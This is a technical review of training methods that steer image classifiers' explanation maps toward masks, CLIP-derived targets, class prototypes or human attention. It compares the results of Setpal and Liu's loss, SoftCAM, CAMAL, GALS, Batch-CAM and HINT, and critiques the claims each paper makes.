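Setpal and Liu's paper is a much better test. It compares the loss with several alternatives on three tasks, with three training runs each. In Waterbirds-100, every training picture shows a waterbird at the waterfront or a landbird on land, and some test pictures swap the backgrounds. Spawrious consists of generated pictures of four dog breeds, and its test pictures show them in places where the training pictures never do. ImageNet-BG contains ImageNet objects with replaced backgrounds. The network needs masks only during training. Waterbirds comes with them, and the researchers used existing segmentation models to draw them for the other two tasks.

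The table gives accuracies in per cent for a ResNet-50 with maps of 14 by 14 cells. "Background share" is the fraction of the total absolute value in the true class's difference map (averaged over the other classes) that lies on the background of the Waterbirds test images.

| Training | Waterbirds: usual background | Waterbirds: swapped | Background share | ImageNet | ImageNet-BG | Spawrious, hardest |
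|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 98.5 | 38.4 | 58.8 | 82.3 | 74.7 | 79.8 |
| Attention module (ABN) | 97.4 | 51.9 | 34.9 | 79.9 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| Grad-CAM target (GALS) | 97.4 | 63.2 | 35.7 | 82.4 | 75.2 | 84.1 |
| Penalty on positive background values (EBL) | 96.3 | 51.5 | 48.2 | 82.7 | 75.8 | 79.4 |
| Causal feature alignment | 93.1 | 77.5 | 16.1 | 79.5 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| Pictures with the background removed | 92.3 | 64.4 | 25.2 | 80.7 | 75.5 | 80.8 |
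| Modified loss | 94.4 | 79.1 | 9.5 | 81.3 | 76.8 | 88.7 |
| Cross-entropy, pasted backgrounds | 95.5 | 92.7 | – | 81.1 | 73.7 | 32.2 |

The modified loss does best among the methods that change the loss or hide the background, though it loses one to four points on familiar backgrounds. Simply removing the background from the training pictures, which the X-ray experiments did not try, works less well, perhaps because a network trained without backgrounds doesn't learn to ignore them.

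Setpal and Liu attribute the weaker results of GALS and EBL on harder tasks partly to unfaithful maps. But they left λ at its default of 1 for GALS, EBL and ABN. The best λ for the X-ray penalty varied greatly between networks, so some of these methods might do much better with a tuned λ.

On Waterbirds, pasting each bird onto a background from the other class raises accuracy on swapped backgrounds to 92.7%, far higher than the modified loss achieves, and combining the two gives 93.4%. Waterbirds has only two kinds of background, so the pasted images closely resemble the test images. On Spawrious, the same technique greatly reduces accuracy.

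The background share also tracks behaviour fairly well. The table gives a share for seven methods on Waterbirds, and ranking them from smallest share to largest gives almost the same order as ranking them from most to least accurate on swapped backgrounds. The other two tasks show a similar pattern. This is some evidence that the maps are faithful, because swapping the background changes the image and doesn't involve the map. An exception is EBL at the coarser resolution of 7 by 7 cells, which has a larger background share than cross-entropy on Waterbirds (56% against 46%) but is more accurate on swapped backgrounds (51% against 42%).

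The accuracy of the masks also matters. Setpal and Liu randomly rotated, shifted and resized the masks, which reduced their overlap with the originals to an IoU of about 50%. They describe the loss of performance as minor, which is true on Waterbirds, where accuracy on swapped backgrounds falls from 79.1% to 76.1%. On the hardest Spawrious task, however, accuracy falls from 88.7% to 80.6%, which removes nearly all of the advantage over cross-entropy. The gain on that task therefore seems to depend on the masks marking the right region.

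Another experiment removes the object instead of changing the background. Hard-ImageNet has 15 classes, such as "snorkel" and "baseball player", in which the surroundings tend to reveal the object. When a grey box covers the object, a network trained with cross-entropy still classifies 78.4% of the pictures correctly, compared with 32.4% for the modified loss and 45.8% with the coarser maps. Random guessing would get about 7%. The modified loss more than halves the network's dependence on the surroundings, but the network still relies on them substantially. Accuracy on the complete pictures falls from 95.8% to 88.5%.

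### SoftCAM: predicting from the map

*SoftCAM* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2026) builds the map into the architecture by moving the averaging step of a standard classifier to the end. A convolutional layer with 1-by-1 filters first turns the activation maps into one evidence map $E^c$ per class. The average of each evidence map is the score for that class, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

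In ResNet-50, averaging before or after weighting gives the same score, so SoftCAM's evidence map is the CAM of the original network. VGG-16, however, has several fully connected layers with ReLUs between them. SoftCAM applies these layers at each location separately, before averaging, which changes the function the network computes.

The loss adds an ElasticNet penalty, a combination of absolute values (lasso) and squares (ridge), to the cross-entropy:

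$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda_1\sum_{i,j,c}|E^c_{ij}|+\lambda_2\sum_{i,j,c}(E^c_{ij})^2.$$

This training uses no mask, so the only belief it encodes is that evidence should be sparse or, with the ridge penalty, consist of many small values. The score is the average of the map, so shrinking the whole map also makes the network less confident, which limits how far training can shrink it.

The lasso penalty doesn't remove the ambiguity that ContrastiveCAM was meant to solve. Suppose a location favours "disease" over "healthy" by 2. The disease and healthy maps can show this as 2 and 0, as 1 and −1, or as 0 and −2. All three pairs give the same probabilities and the same lasso penalty of 2, but in the last pair the disease map is blank at a location that suggests disease. The ridge penalty removes the ambiguity because the squares add up to 4, 2 and 4, so it is lowest for 1 and −1.

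The preprint, *Soft-CAM* (Berens, 2025), uses 45,923 photographs of the retina (with or without diabetic retinopathy), 34,962 OCT scans, which are cross-sections of the retina (with or without deposits called drusen), and 14,863 chest X-rays (with or without pneumonia). Clinicians had marked the lesions in 65 of the photographs and 40 of the scans, and the X-rays came with boxes around the affected areas.

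Accuracy hardly changed. ResNet-50 scored 0.899, 0.994 and 0.953 on the three tasks, and 0.895, 0.996 and 0.941 with a lasso penalty. The explanation scores for ResNet-50 are below. Precision, which measures alignment, is the share of the 15 highest-ranked patches that overlap a clinician's annotation. Deletion is the deletion-test score for those patches (lower is better).

| Map | Retina photographs: precision | Deletion | OCT: precision | Deletion | Chest X-rays: precision | Deletion |
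|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| SoftCAM, no penalty | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| SoftCAM, lasso | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

The lasso version has the highest precision on all three tasks and by far the best deletion score on OCT. But on retina photographs, both versions of SoftCAM have worse deletion scores than all five older methods, so alignment improved there without any gain in faithfulness. Djoumessi and Berens suggest that networks may use signals that clinicians don't recognise.

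Another set of scores, on chest X-rays, helps separate the effect of the architecture from that of the penalty. In ResNet-50's unpenalised SoftCAM map, 52.6% of the positive evidence lies inside the clinicians' boxes, compared with 52.5% for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network, as we would expect if the maps are in principle the same. The lasso penalty raises this share to 65.4% but lowers a measure of how fully the map covers the boxes from 0.251 to 0.182. The ridge penalty lowers the share to 44.0% but raises the coverage measure to 0.316. For ResNet-50, then, the benefit comes from the penalty, and which penalty is better depends on whether a doctor minds false alarms or missed areas more.

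One column of the OCT precision figures may be a copying error. For each of the five older methods, the preprint lists the same precision to two decimal places for ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and two different networks are unlikely to agree so closely.

### What an exact sum guarantees

Setpal and Liu correctly prove that if a cell of a difference map is zero for every pair of classes, that cell adds nothing to any score difference. They also describe this as a guarantee about regions of the image. That doesn't follow, because the cells belong to the last convolutional layer, and in a deep network a cell's receptive field can cover most or all of the image.

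An early layer might detect water and pass the result to the cells over the bird. Those cells could add 2 to the score for "waterbird" because of the water, while the background cells stay at zero. The modified loss would be 0.127, the same as for a network that recognises the bird. Setpal and Liu say that their method doesn't extend naturally to vision transformers because attention mixes information from different places. Stacked convolutions also mix information from different places, though more gradually.

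Their results are consistent with some leakage of this kind. The background share on Waterbirds averages only 9.5%, yet swapping the background lowers accuracy from 94.4% to 79.1%. This isn't proof of leakage, because some images may have a much larger share than the average. The deletion scores for SoftCAM on retina photographs may have a similar cause, because the test removes patches of 33 by 33 pixels, while the map ranks cells that depend on much larger areas.

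Smaller receptive fields would make the guarantee stronger. SoftCAM grew out of an earlier model with sparse evidence maps. That model was based on BagNet, a network in which each cell depends only on a small patch of the image, so an exact sum over cells is also an exact sum over patches. Djoumessi and Berens gave up this property to use standard networks.

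## Segmentation masks as the target for class activation maps

Setpal and Liu's loss keeps evidence off the background but doesn't specify how it should spread over the object. In *CAMAL* (Class Activation Map Attention Learning), Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) also want the network's Grad-CAM map, which they call its "attention", to be high over the whole object. Their target is a segmentation mask, which marks every pixel of the object. Many image collections already include such masks, and software such as Meta's SAM 3 can draw them from a text prompt.

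### The mean inside the mask and the mean outside

Let $H$ be the Grad-CAM map for an image's true class, scaled to values between 0 and 1, and let $M$ be the mask. CAMAL computes the mean of the map inside the object, α, and the mean outside it, β:

$$\alpha=\frac{\sum_{i,j}H_{ij}M_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}},\qquad \beta=\frac{\sum_{i,j}H_{ij}(1-M_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}(1-M_{ij})}.$$

The regularisation term is λ(β − α), averaged over the images in a training batch. In all the experiments λ was 1.

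We can compute it for the three-by-three map from the first section, divided by its highest value, if the object covers the centre cell and its four direct neighbours:

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.25&0\\0.25&1&0.25\\0&0&0.75\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&1&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The five object cells add up to 1.75, so α = 0.35. The four corners add up to 0.75, so β = 0.19, and the term is 0.19 − 0.35 = −0.16. Setting the bottom right corner to 0 lowers the term to −0.35. Also raising all five object cells to 1 lowers it to −1, its minimum. A penalty that only suppresses the background would reach its minimum once the corner is 0, and it would be just as low for a map with no activation anywhere.

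Hundal and colleagues compared the two formulas by treating altered copies of the masks as maps. When they shrank the copies, the suppress-only penalty didn't change. When they shifted the copies on pictures of pets, the correlation between the size of the shift and the penalty was 0.98 for CAMAL and 0.50 for the suppress-only version. But this comparison involved no training, and the paper reports no network trained with accurate masks and a suppress-only penalty, so it's unclear how much the α term contributes.

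The α term also adds a disputable belief. The loss is lowest when the map is equally high over the entire object, but a dog's ears and muzzle may be more useful than its flank for identifying its breed. Hundal and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about this, and side with those who want a network to consider the whole object. A segmentation mask can't be used to resolve the disagreement, because it records where the object is and not which parts distinguish it from similar objects.

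Because the loss takes separate means over object and background cells, a single background cell has little effect on it when the object is small. On a 7 by 7 map with an object of five cells, full activation on one background cell adds only 1/44, or about 0.02, to the loss. A network that relied on a tag in the corner of an X-ray would therefore incur only a small penalty. The penalty on X-ray tags in an earlier section sums over the marked cells instead, so its strength doesn't depend on how much other background there is.

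### Every image's map in one backward pass

Grad-CAM needs the gradient of an image's class score with respect to that image's activations. A backward pass computes this gradient by working back from the score through the layers. Computing it separately for each image in a batch of 32 adds 32 backward passes to every training step.

Hundal and colleagues instead add up the class scores of the whole batch and differentiate the sum once. If $y_b$ is the score of image $b$ and $A_b$ its activations, then

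$$\frac{\partial}{\partial A_b}\sum_{b'}y_{b'}=\frac{\partial y_b}{\partial A_b},\qquad\text{provided that}\quad \frac{\partial y_{b'}}{\partial A_b}=0\ \text{ for } b'\neq b.$$

Suppose two images have one activation each, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and scores of $3a_1$ and $5a_2$. The sum of the scores, $3a_1+5a_2$, has slopes of 3 and 5, the same as the separate scores.

The shortcut requires that no image's score depends on another image's activations. Batch normalisation, a common type of layer, violates this condition during training because it rescales activations using the mean and spread of the whole batch. If such a layer subtracts the batch mean in the example, the scores become $3(a_1-a_2)/2$ and $5(a_2-a_1)/2$. The first score then has a slope of 1.5 in $a_1$, but the sum has a slope of −1, so the first image's map would have the wrong sign. Only layers after the chosen activations matter.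 In ResNet-18, batch normalisation directly follows the last convolution, so the shortcut is exact only if Grad-CAM uses that normalisation layer's output. The paper states the condition but doesn't discuss batch normalisation.

With the shortcut, CAMAL made training 0.2 to 5% slower for ResNet-18 and 30 to 73% slower for the other five networks. Hundal and colleagues attribute the difference to network size, but EfficientNet-B0 slowed the most even though it has fewer weights than ResNet-18. CAMAL adds no computation once the network is trained.

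### Targets derived from CLIP

Earlier researchers had avoided masks by having another network produce the targets. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learned from 400 million captioned images to recognise which caption belongs to which image. Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, give it a picture and a phrase such as "a photo of a bird", and apply Grad-CAM to the score for how well the two match. The resulting map, scaled to values between 0 and 1, is the target $A$. Their method, GALS, then penalises the classifier's input gradient wherever the target is low:

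$$\lambda\sum_p(1-A_p)\left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_p}\right|,$$

where $p$ runs over the pixels. (Setpal and Liu tested a variant that penalises Grad-CAM.) Nobody has to mark any images, but a person still states the belief, in words.

On Waterbirds-100, where backgrounds are misleading, GALS with phrases about birds raised accuracy in the worst group, such as waterbirds on land, from 34.3% to 56.7%. Petryk and colleagues then kept the same training pictures and labels but used phrases such as "a photo of a landscape", and tested whether the network could classify the background. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 72.9% to 80.2%. This is good evidence that the content of the belief matters here, because the network learned more about whichever feature the phrases described.

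RISE maps, which the training doesn't penalise, had their highest value on the bird in 59.3% of the pictures with GALS and 46.5% without it. GALS fails when CLIP can't find the object, as with some cluttered plates of meat.

Two later methods change how the target is made or used. *PARIC* (Nautiyal, Arranz Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025) allows for CLIP's uncertainty by drawing 50 slightly different maps for each picture and taking their mean or median. On Waterbirds-100, the median version scored 96.8% and GALS 96.7%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Both scores are surprisingly high, since Petryk and colleagues report 79.7% for GALS, averaged over the four groups. Setpal and Liu's GALS network came near 97% only when the backgrounds matched those in training, so the same may be true of *PARIC*'s test.

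*Learning to Look* (Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi, 2025) uses the map from a CLIP-based segmentation model as the target and compares it with the classifier's CAM by KL divergence. On DecoyMNIST, where the digits appear with misleading grey patches, accuracy rose from 52.8% to 96.2%. Ross and colleagues' input-gradient penalty reached 99.0% on the same dataset with hand-specified masks. On ColoredMNIST, where each digit has its own colour in training and the colours are reversed in the test, accuracy rose from 0.1% to 64.9%. Colour and shape occupy the same place in these images, so Yang and colleagues reduced the target to a thin band along the digit's outline, which adds a belief about shape that didn't come from CLIP.

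Hundal and colleagues argue from a pilot study with photographs of pets and flowers that targets from CLIP are untrustworthy. In their examples, the CLIP maps cover only fragments of the object or fall on the background. They give no overall IoU between these maps and the masks, so we don't know how bad the average target is.

### Alignment on pets, flowers and breast scans

The main experiments use six networks pretrained on ImageNet. ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-T and EfficientNet-B0 are convolutional, ViT-B/16 and SwinV2-T are transformers, and MaxViT-T combines the two designs. A transformer processes an image as a sequence of patches, and CAMAL puts the patches back on a grid to obtain maps. The tasks are to classify pets by breed (Oxford-IIIT Pets), flowers into 102 kinds (Oxford Flowers), and breast ultrasound scans as normal, benign or malignant (BUSI).

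Hundal and colleagues ran ten-fold cross-validation for each of the 18 combinations of network and task. They compared CAMAL against training that doesn't supervise the maps and against a version that uses CLIP-derived targets. The paper doesn't specify whether this version has the α term, so it may differ from CAMAL in its formula as well as its targets.

The table shows the results on Pets in per cent. CAMAL has two accuracy figures because the researchers trained it separately for each comparison. The first figure is from the comparison with no supervision, and the second is from the comparison with CLIP.

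| Network | IoU: no supervision | CLIP-derived | CAMAL | Accuracy: no supervision | CLIP-derived | CAMAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10.8 | 2.5 | 67.1 | 73.9 | 73.1 | 78.2 / 77.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 3.7 | 3.8 | 71.3 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 81.5 / 80.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 71.3 | 83.4 | 85.7 | 85.6 / 85.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 7.9 | 3.2 | 80.2 | 86.6 | 85.9 | 84.0 / 85.5 |
| SwinV2-T | 8.9 | 5.1 | 73.2 | 89.4 | 91.5 | 90.8 / 90.6 |
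| MaxViT-T | 7.5 | 4.8 | 74.0 | 93.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 / 94.1 |

CAMAL's IoU is far higher in all 18 combinations, at about 70 to 81% on Flowers and 34 to 44% on the breast scans. The CLIP-derived version has a lower IoU than no supervision in 12 of the 18.

The gap is partly due to Hundal and colleagues' high threshold, which counts only cells above 0.7. A map can therefore lie entirely on the object and still have a low IoU. For example, the unsupervised ResNet-18's score of 10.8% would fit a map whose cells above 0.7 all lie on the pet but cover a tenth of it. CAMAL trains every object cell towards 1, and so above the threshold.

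We could tell a small map from a misplaced one by checking whether its highest value lies on the object, as Petryk and colleagues did. Hundal and colleagues reject this test because it ignores the rest of the map, but it would have been a useful addition. Their pictures do suggest that the CLIP-derived version's maps are often misplaced, since they vary most near the edges of the image.

A normal breast scan has no lesion, so its mask should be empty, and computing α would require dividing by zero. The paper doesn't explain how it handles these scans. It also isn't obvious what the belief should be for them, because a doctor has to look everywhere to conclude that nothing is wrong.

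### Deletion and insertion

Hundal and colleagues ran the deletion and insertion tests on one image per class in each of the ten rounds, using black for missing pixels. Averaged over all networks and tasks, CAMAL did better than CLIP-derived targets on both tests, with a 39% lower area under the deletion curve and a 35.3% higher area under the insertion curve.

CAMAL's improvements over no supervision were much smaller, at 13.6% and 6.4%. If CAMAL's own scores were similar in the two comparisons, the CLIP-derived version made the maps less faithful than no supervision did, with a deletion area about 42% higher and an insertion area about 21% lower. The paper's headline gain of over 35% therefore depends heavily on a poor baseline.

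Even the smaller improvements are hard to interpret. *Making Sense of Dependence* warns that insertion into a black image favours maps that cover a wide area, and CAMAL trains networks to produce maps that fill the object. Deleting pixels in the order given by such a map removes the whole animal early, which would lower almost any classifier's confidence. A useful control would be to run the tests on the network without supervision, using the segmentation mask as its map. If that scored as well as CAMAL, the improvement would show only that classifiers rely on the object, not that CAMAL's maps better reflect what its networks use.

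*Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization* (2026) gives another reason to check with a map that the training doesn't target. It uses masks of product defects to train the average of a layer's activation maps. Those averages then located the defects better, but the Grad-CAM maps of the same networks hardly changed. Of the four convolutional networks, only ResNet50 improved significantly on Grad-CAM, and ConvNeXt-T's Grad-CAM score was identical with and without the supervision. CAMAL avoids this failure by training Grad-CAM directly, but Hundal and colleagues also use Grad-CAM to judge the result.

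### Accuracy without alignment

CAMAL has higher average accuracy than unsupervised training in 16 of the 18 combinations, and the difference is statistically significant in most. For ResNet-18 on Pets, accuracy rises from 73.9% to 78.2%. But the CLIP-derived version is about as accurate as CAMAL overall. CAMAL does better in nine combinations, the CLIP-derived version in eight, and they tie in one. Averaged over all 18, CAMAL is 3.1 points more accurate than unsupervised training, and the CLIP-derived version is 1.9 points more accurate.

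A network whose maps barely overlap the object can get most of the same improvement in accuracy. Hundal and colleagues conclude that this kind of supervision helps accuracy wherever the regions come from, and that its main benefit is better maps. The results also mean we can't generally credit the accuracy gain to the network focusing on the right region.

The gains differ between networks, which the averages don't show. For ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-T, CAMAL gains about 5 points over no supervision and the CLIP-derived version about 1. On Pets, ResNet-18 gains nothing from the CLIP-derived targets, and CAMAL's lead over them is statistically significant. For the other four networks, CAMAL gains 2.0 points and the CLIP-derived version 2.3. The right region may therefore matter for the first two networks, but we should be cautious because this split was chosen after seeing the results.

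Some of the gain may come from more stable training. ViT-B/16 without supervision averaged 70.3% on the breast scans, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points over the ten rounds, so some rounds probably scored very poorly. CAMAL raised the average by 12.0 points, and the CLIP-derived version raised it by 12.3. Similarly, a smoothness penalty without a phone target helped the speech recognisers, and random masks helped one of the chest X-ray classifiers.

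These results are consistent with the Waterbirds experiments, where the choice of words clearly affected what the network learned. The background in Waterbirds was misleading, and the test pictures revealed whether a network used it. Pets, Flowers and the breast scans have no known spurious signal, and their test images come from the same collection as the training images, so a network that uses some background still scores nearly as well. Hundal and colleagues didn't test CAMAL on changed backgrounds, where accurate masks should help most.

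Another useful check would be to train with deliberately wrong masks, such as the mask of another picture or a disc in the middle. Hundal and colleagues note that the objects are typically in the centre, so a disc might work nearly as well as the real masks. In *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026) ran a similar check on models that answer questions about images. Their method trains a model to attend to the objects it mentions in each step of its reasoning. They found that the attention of such models tends towards the image border, but that training it towards the centre couldn't explain the method's gains.

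Berger and colleagues also found that the models mostly changed their reasoning text to fit their existing attention, writing shorter steps about larger regions. Attention to the mentioned regions also increased when the researchers held the text constant. In CAMAL, the target is a fixed mask, so the network can't lower the loss by changing it.

### Four games

Hundal and colleagues also tried CAMAL in ViZDoom, a set of tasks based on the shooter game *Doom*. In three of the tasks they used, the player shoots monsters, and in the fourth it dodges projectiles. The network learns by trial and error from rewards, so there is no correct class whose score Grad-CAM could explain, and they used the network's estimate of the future reward instead.

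Over five training runs per game, CAMAL's maps overlapped the relevant objects significantly more than maps from ordinary training did. The average return (the total reward per game) was also higher, but not significantly. The maps explain the network's estimate of its return, not its choice of actions, and a network could base that estimate on the monsters but choose its moves using something else. Hundal and colleagues didn't run deletion and insertion tests on the games, or compare CAMAL with CLIP-derived targets, which would be slow to compute for each new frame.

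### Class averages in place of masks

*Batch-CAM* (Ignesti, Moroni and Martinelli, 2025) uses a prototype as the target for each class, which is the average of all the training images in that class, so it uses neither masks nor another network. The prototype for handwritten threes, for example, is a blurred three.

They propose two losses. The Prototype Loss compares each image's Grad-CAM map $H_i$ with the prototype $P_c$ of its class, so the regularisation term is $\lambda D(H_i,P_c)$. The mismatch $D$ is either an absolute difference, a squared difference or a measure of structural similarity. The Batch-CAM Loss first averages over the $N_c$ images of class $c$ in the batch:

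$$\bar A^k=\frac1{N_c}\sum_i A_i^k,\qquad \bar w_k=\frac1Z\sum_{u,v}\Big(\frac1{N_c}\sum_i\frac{\partial y_i^c}{\partial A^k_{i,uv}}\Big),$$

where $A_i^k$ is the $k$-th activation map of image $i$, and $Z$ is the number of cells. It then builds one Grad-CAM map from these averages and compares it with the prototype.

The Batch-CAM Loss allows individual maps to be wrong if their errors cancel out in the average. Suppose there is one filter with a weight of 1, the prototype is (1, 1), and two images have maps of (2, 0) and (0, 2). The average map is (1, 1), so the Batch-CAM Loss is zero. The Prototype Loss, calculated as the sum of absolute differences, is 2 for each image.

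Ignesti and colleagues tested both losses on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), and accuracy hardly changed. On MNIST, ConvNeXt-V2 scored 99.72% with the Batch-CAM Loss and 99.71% without it. On Fashion-MNIST, ResNet18 scored 94.99% against 94.82%, a difference of 17 images in a test set of 10,000. ConvNeXt-V2 did best on that dataset without either loss. These are the best results among six variants of the losses and the baseline, so differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

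Averaged over a class, the activation maps look like digits or clothes after training with the Batch-CAM Loss and like shapeless patches without it. This resemblance was judged by eye, and the training directly targets it. Ignesti and colleagues report no IoU, deletion or insertion scores. They write that the method suppresses spurious features, but neither dataset contains a known spurious signal that could test this claim.

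A class average summarizes the pixels, not anybody's belief about what matters. Using it as a target assumes that bright pixels are relevant and dark ones aren't, which is only roughly reasonable for white digits on black. For example, a three differs from an eight in the gaps on its left side, but the average three is dark there, so the target discourages the network from using the gaps.

Ignesti and colleagues recognise that all the images of a class must share a layout, or averaging them will produce a blurred prototype. A spurious signal makes this worse. If every X-ray of a sick patient had the same tag in the same corner, the average would blur the lungs but keep the tag sharp, and the loss would train the network to look at the tag. A person drawing a mask could leave the tag out, but a class average includes whatever the images have in common. DecoyMNIST would test this directly,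 because its grey patches would appear in the corners of every prototype.

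## Human attention as the target, and a test with irrelevant regions

People tend to look at the parts of an image that matter for the task they are doing, so a record of where they looked can serve as a target for a network. Nobody has to outline objects or say in words which parts matter. Researchers have tried this with networks that answer questions about images and with agents that learn to play games or drive by copying people.

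### HINT: ranking image regions as people do

In visual question answering, a network receives an image and a question and gives a short answer. It can often do well while ignoring the image. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that answers "yellow" when asked about the colour of bananas, however ripe the ones in the picture are. The paper's method, HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning), fine-tunes a trained network so that its answers depend on the image regions people used.

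The human data come from *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2016). Online workers saw a blurred image and a question, and used the mouse to sharpen the parts they needed to see. The maps record these deliberate choices, not eye movements. As a check, a second group tried to answer from the partly sharpened images alone. Such maps were available for about 6% of HINT's data.

The network, called UpDn, uses an object detector to pick out regions of the image and describes each one with a list of features. It weights the regions by their relevance to the question and computes the answer from the weighted sum and the question. HINT gives each region $r$ a human score and a network score:

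$$s_r=\frac{E_{\text{in}}(r)}{E_{\text{in}}(r)+E_{\text{out}}(r)},\qquad \alpha_r=\sum_i\frac{\partial o}{\partial P^r_i}.$$

$E_{\text{in}}$ and $E_{\text{out}}$ are the averages of the human map inside and outside the region, $o$ is the network's score for the correct answer, and $P^r_i$ is the region's $i$-th feature. HINT thus trains gradients, not activations. The two scores have different scales, so the loss compares only their order:

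$$L=\sum_{(r',r)\in\mathcal S}|\alpha_{r'}-\alpha_r|+\lambda L_{\text{task}},$$

where $\mathcal S$ contains the pairs of regions that the network and people rank in opposite orders. Here λ multiplies the task loss. Its value of 10 amounts to a regularisation weight of 0.1.

Suppose people give three regions scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the network's gradients for them are 1, 3 and 2. The first region's gradient is 2 below the second's and 1 below the third's, so the loss is 2 + 1 = 3. Moving the first region to the top would bring the loss to zero. Shrinking all three gradients to a tenth of their size would also cut the loss, to 0.3, without correcting the order.

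Selvaraju and colleagues tested HINT on VQA-CP, a benchmark that divides existing questions so that the common answers differ between training and test. For questions that begin "What sport", the most common answer might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test, so a network that memorises the usual answers will do badly. HINT raised UpDn's accuracy from 39.5% to 46.7% on VQA-CP, and from 62.9% to 63.4% on VQAv2, the ordinary version of the collection. Most of the gain on VQA-CP came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.3%. Accuracy on questions about numbers fell from 12.0% to 10.6%.

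Applying the same ranking loss to the attention weights that UpDn gives the regions had no such effect (39.4%). The researchers argue that later layers can discard a region whatever its weight. To check this, they hid regions one at a time and measured how much the answer's score changed. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients and only 0.10 with the attention weights.

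HINT also improved alignment on new images. The rank correlation between the network's scores and the human ones rose from −0.09 to 0.18, which is still low. In a study of captioning networks, 42 online workers compared maps from before and after HINT. They found the HINT maps more reasonable in 49.9% of cases and the original ones in 33.1%. The study measured whether the maps look right to people, and gives no evidence that people could use the maps to predict or correct the network.

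### The same training with the wrong regions

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested whether the human regions caused the gain. It repeated HINT and a similar method, SCR, which penalises the network when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does. It ran each method with four kinds of target: the human scores, reversed scores ($1-s_r$) that favour irrelevant regions, fixed random scores, and random scores redrawn in every pass through the data.

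The table shows averages over five runs, in per cent. The correlation is between the network's region scores and those derived from people. The last row shows a method that uses no regions.

| Training | VQA-CP: training | VQA-CP: test | Test, yes/no | Test, other | VQAv2: validation | Correlation, VQA-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 84.0 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 | 64.4 | 0.01 |
| HINT, human | 73.9 | 48.2 | 65.2 | 47.5 | 61.3 | 0.10 |
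| HINT, irrelevant | 71.2 | 48.0 | 67.2 | 47.1 | 60.3 | 0.00 |
| HINT, random | 72.0 | 48.1 | 66.9 | 46.9 | 59.5 | 0.05 |
| HINT, changing random | 71.9 | 48.1 | 67.1 | 46.9 | 59.4 | 0.06 |
| SCR, human | 75.9 | 49.1 | 70.3 | 48.0 | 61.3 | 0.03 |
| SCR, irrelevant | 75.7 | 49.2 | 73.4 | 46.4 | 59.1 | 0.06 |
| SCR, random | 70.0 | 49.1 | 74.7 | 45.1 | 61.4 | −0.03 |
| SCR, changing random | 69.6 | 49.2 | 74.7 | 45.1 | 61.5 | −0.04 |
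| Zero target | 78.0 | 48.9 | 69.8 | 47.8 | 62.6 | −0.11 |

On the VQA-CP test, it made no difference which regions the training favoured. The four versions of HINT scored within 0.2 points of one another, as did the four versions of SCR. No two versions of the same method differed significantly (every p-value was at least 0.3), but every version differed clearly from UpDn. HINT with human scores and each other version of HINT were either both right or both wrong on about 90 to 92% of the questions.

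Random scores that keep changing give a network no information about where to look. The order of any two regions' gradients disagrees with the scores about half the time, so on average the HINT loss is half the sum of all the differences between the regions' gradients. Training can lower this average only by making the gradients more equal, yet accuracy rose by eight points.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to a regularisation effect, in which the extra loss disrupts the network enough that it relies less on the answers that were common in training. "No" is more common than "yes" in the VQA-CP training set, but less common in the test set. A network that answers "no" less often will therefore score higher on the test even if it uses the image no better. The drop in training accuracy, from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%, and the lower accuracy on VQAv2, where the same answers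 are common in training and testing, are both consistent with this explanation.

HINT's original results showed a small gain on VQAv2. Shrestha and colleagues also saw small gains there when they fine-tuned on the whole training set. The losses in the table come from fine-tuning only on questions that have human data, the same method that produced their gains on VQA-CP.

To test their explanation, they replaced the region loss with one that trains the network to give every answer a score of zero:

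$$L=\text{BCE}(p,a)+\lambda\,\text{BCE}(p,0).$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, $p$ is the network's score for an answer, and $a$ is the correct value of that score. The sum is lowest at $p=a/(1+\lambda)$, so with λ = 1 the ideal score for a correct answer falls from 1 to 0.5. With this loss applied to a fixed 1% of the training questions, the network reached 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CP, better than with HINT and almost as good as with SCR. The loss lowers the ideal scores of all answers by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. The formula therefore doesn't fully explain the benefit, which must come from how fine-tuning approaches those scores.

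Shrestha and colleagues also measured how often correct answers were properly grounded, meaning that the region that affected the answer most was among the three that mattered most to people. Even with human scores as the target, this held for only 29.8% of HINT's correct answers and 19.8% of SCR's. Both figures were higher than with wrong targets, so the human data improved alignment somewhat. The correlations in the table are mixed, since SCR scored higher with irrelevant regions than with human ones.

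### What the test refutes, and two replies

The experiment refutes the claim that HINT and SCR do better on VQA-CP because they rely on the regions people use. It doesn't show that human regions are useless in training, partly because VQA-CP is a poor test of this. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) criticises almost all published methods for VQA-CP because their designs exploit the known change in common answers between the training and test sets. When forgetting the common training answers adds eight points, that gain can hide a smaller benefit from using the right regions.

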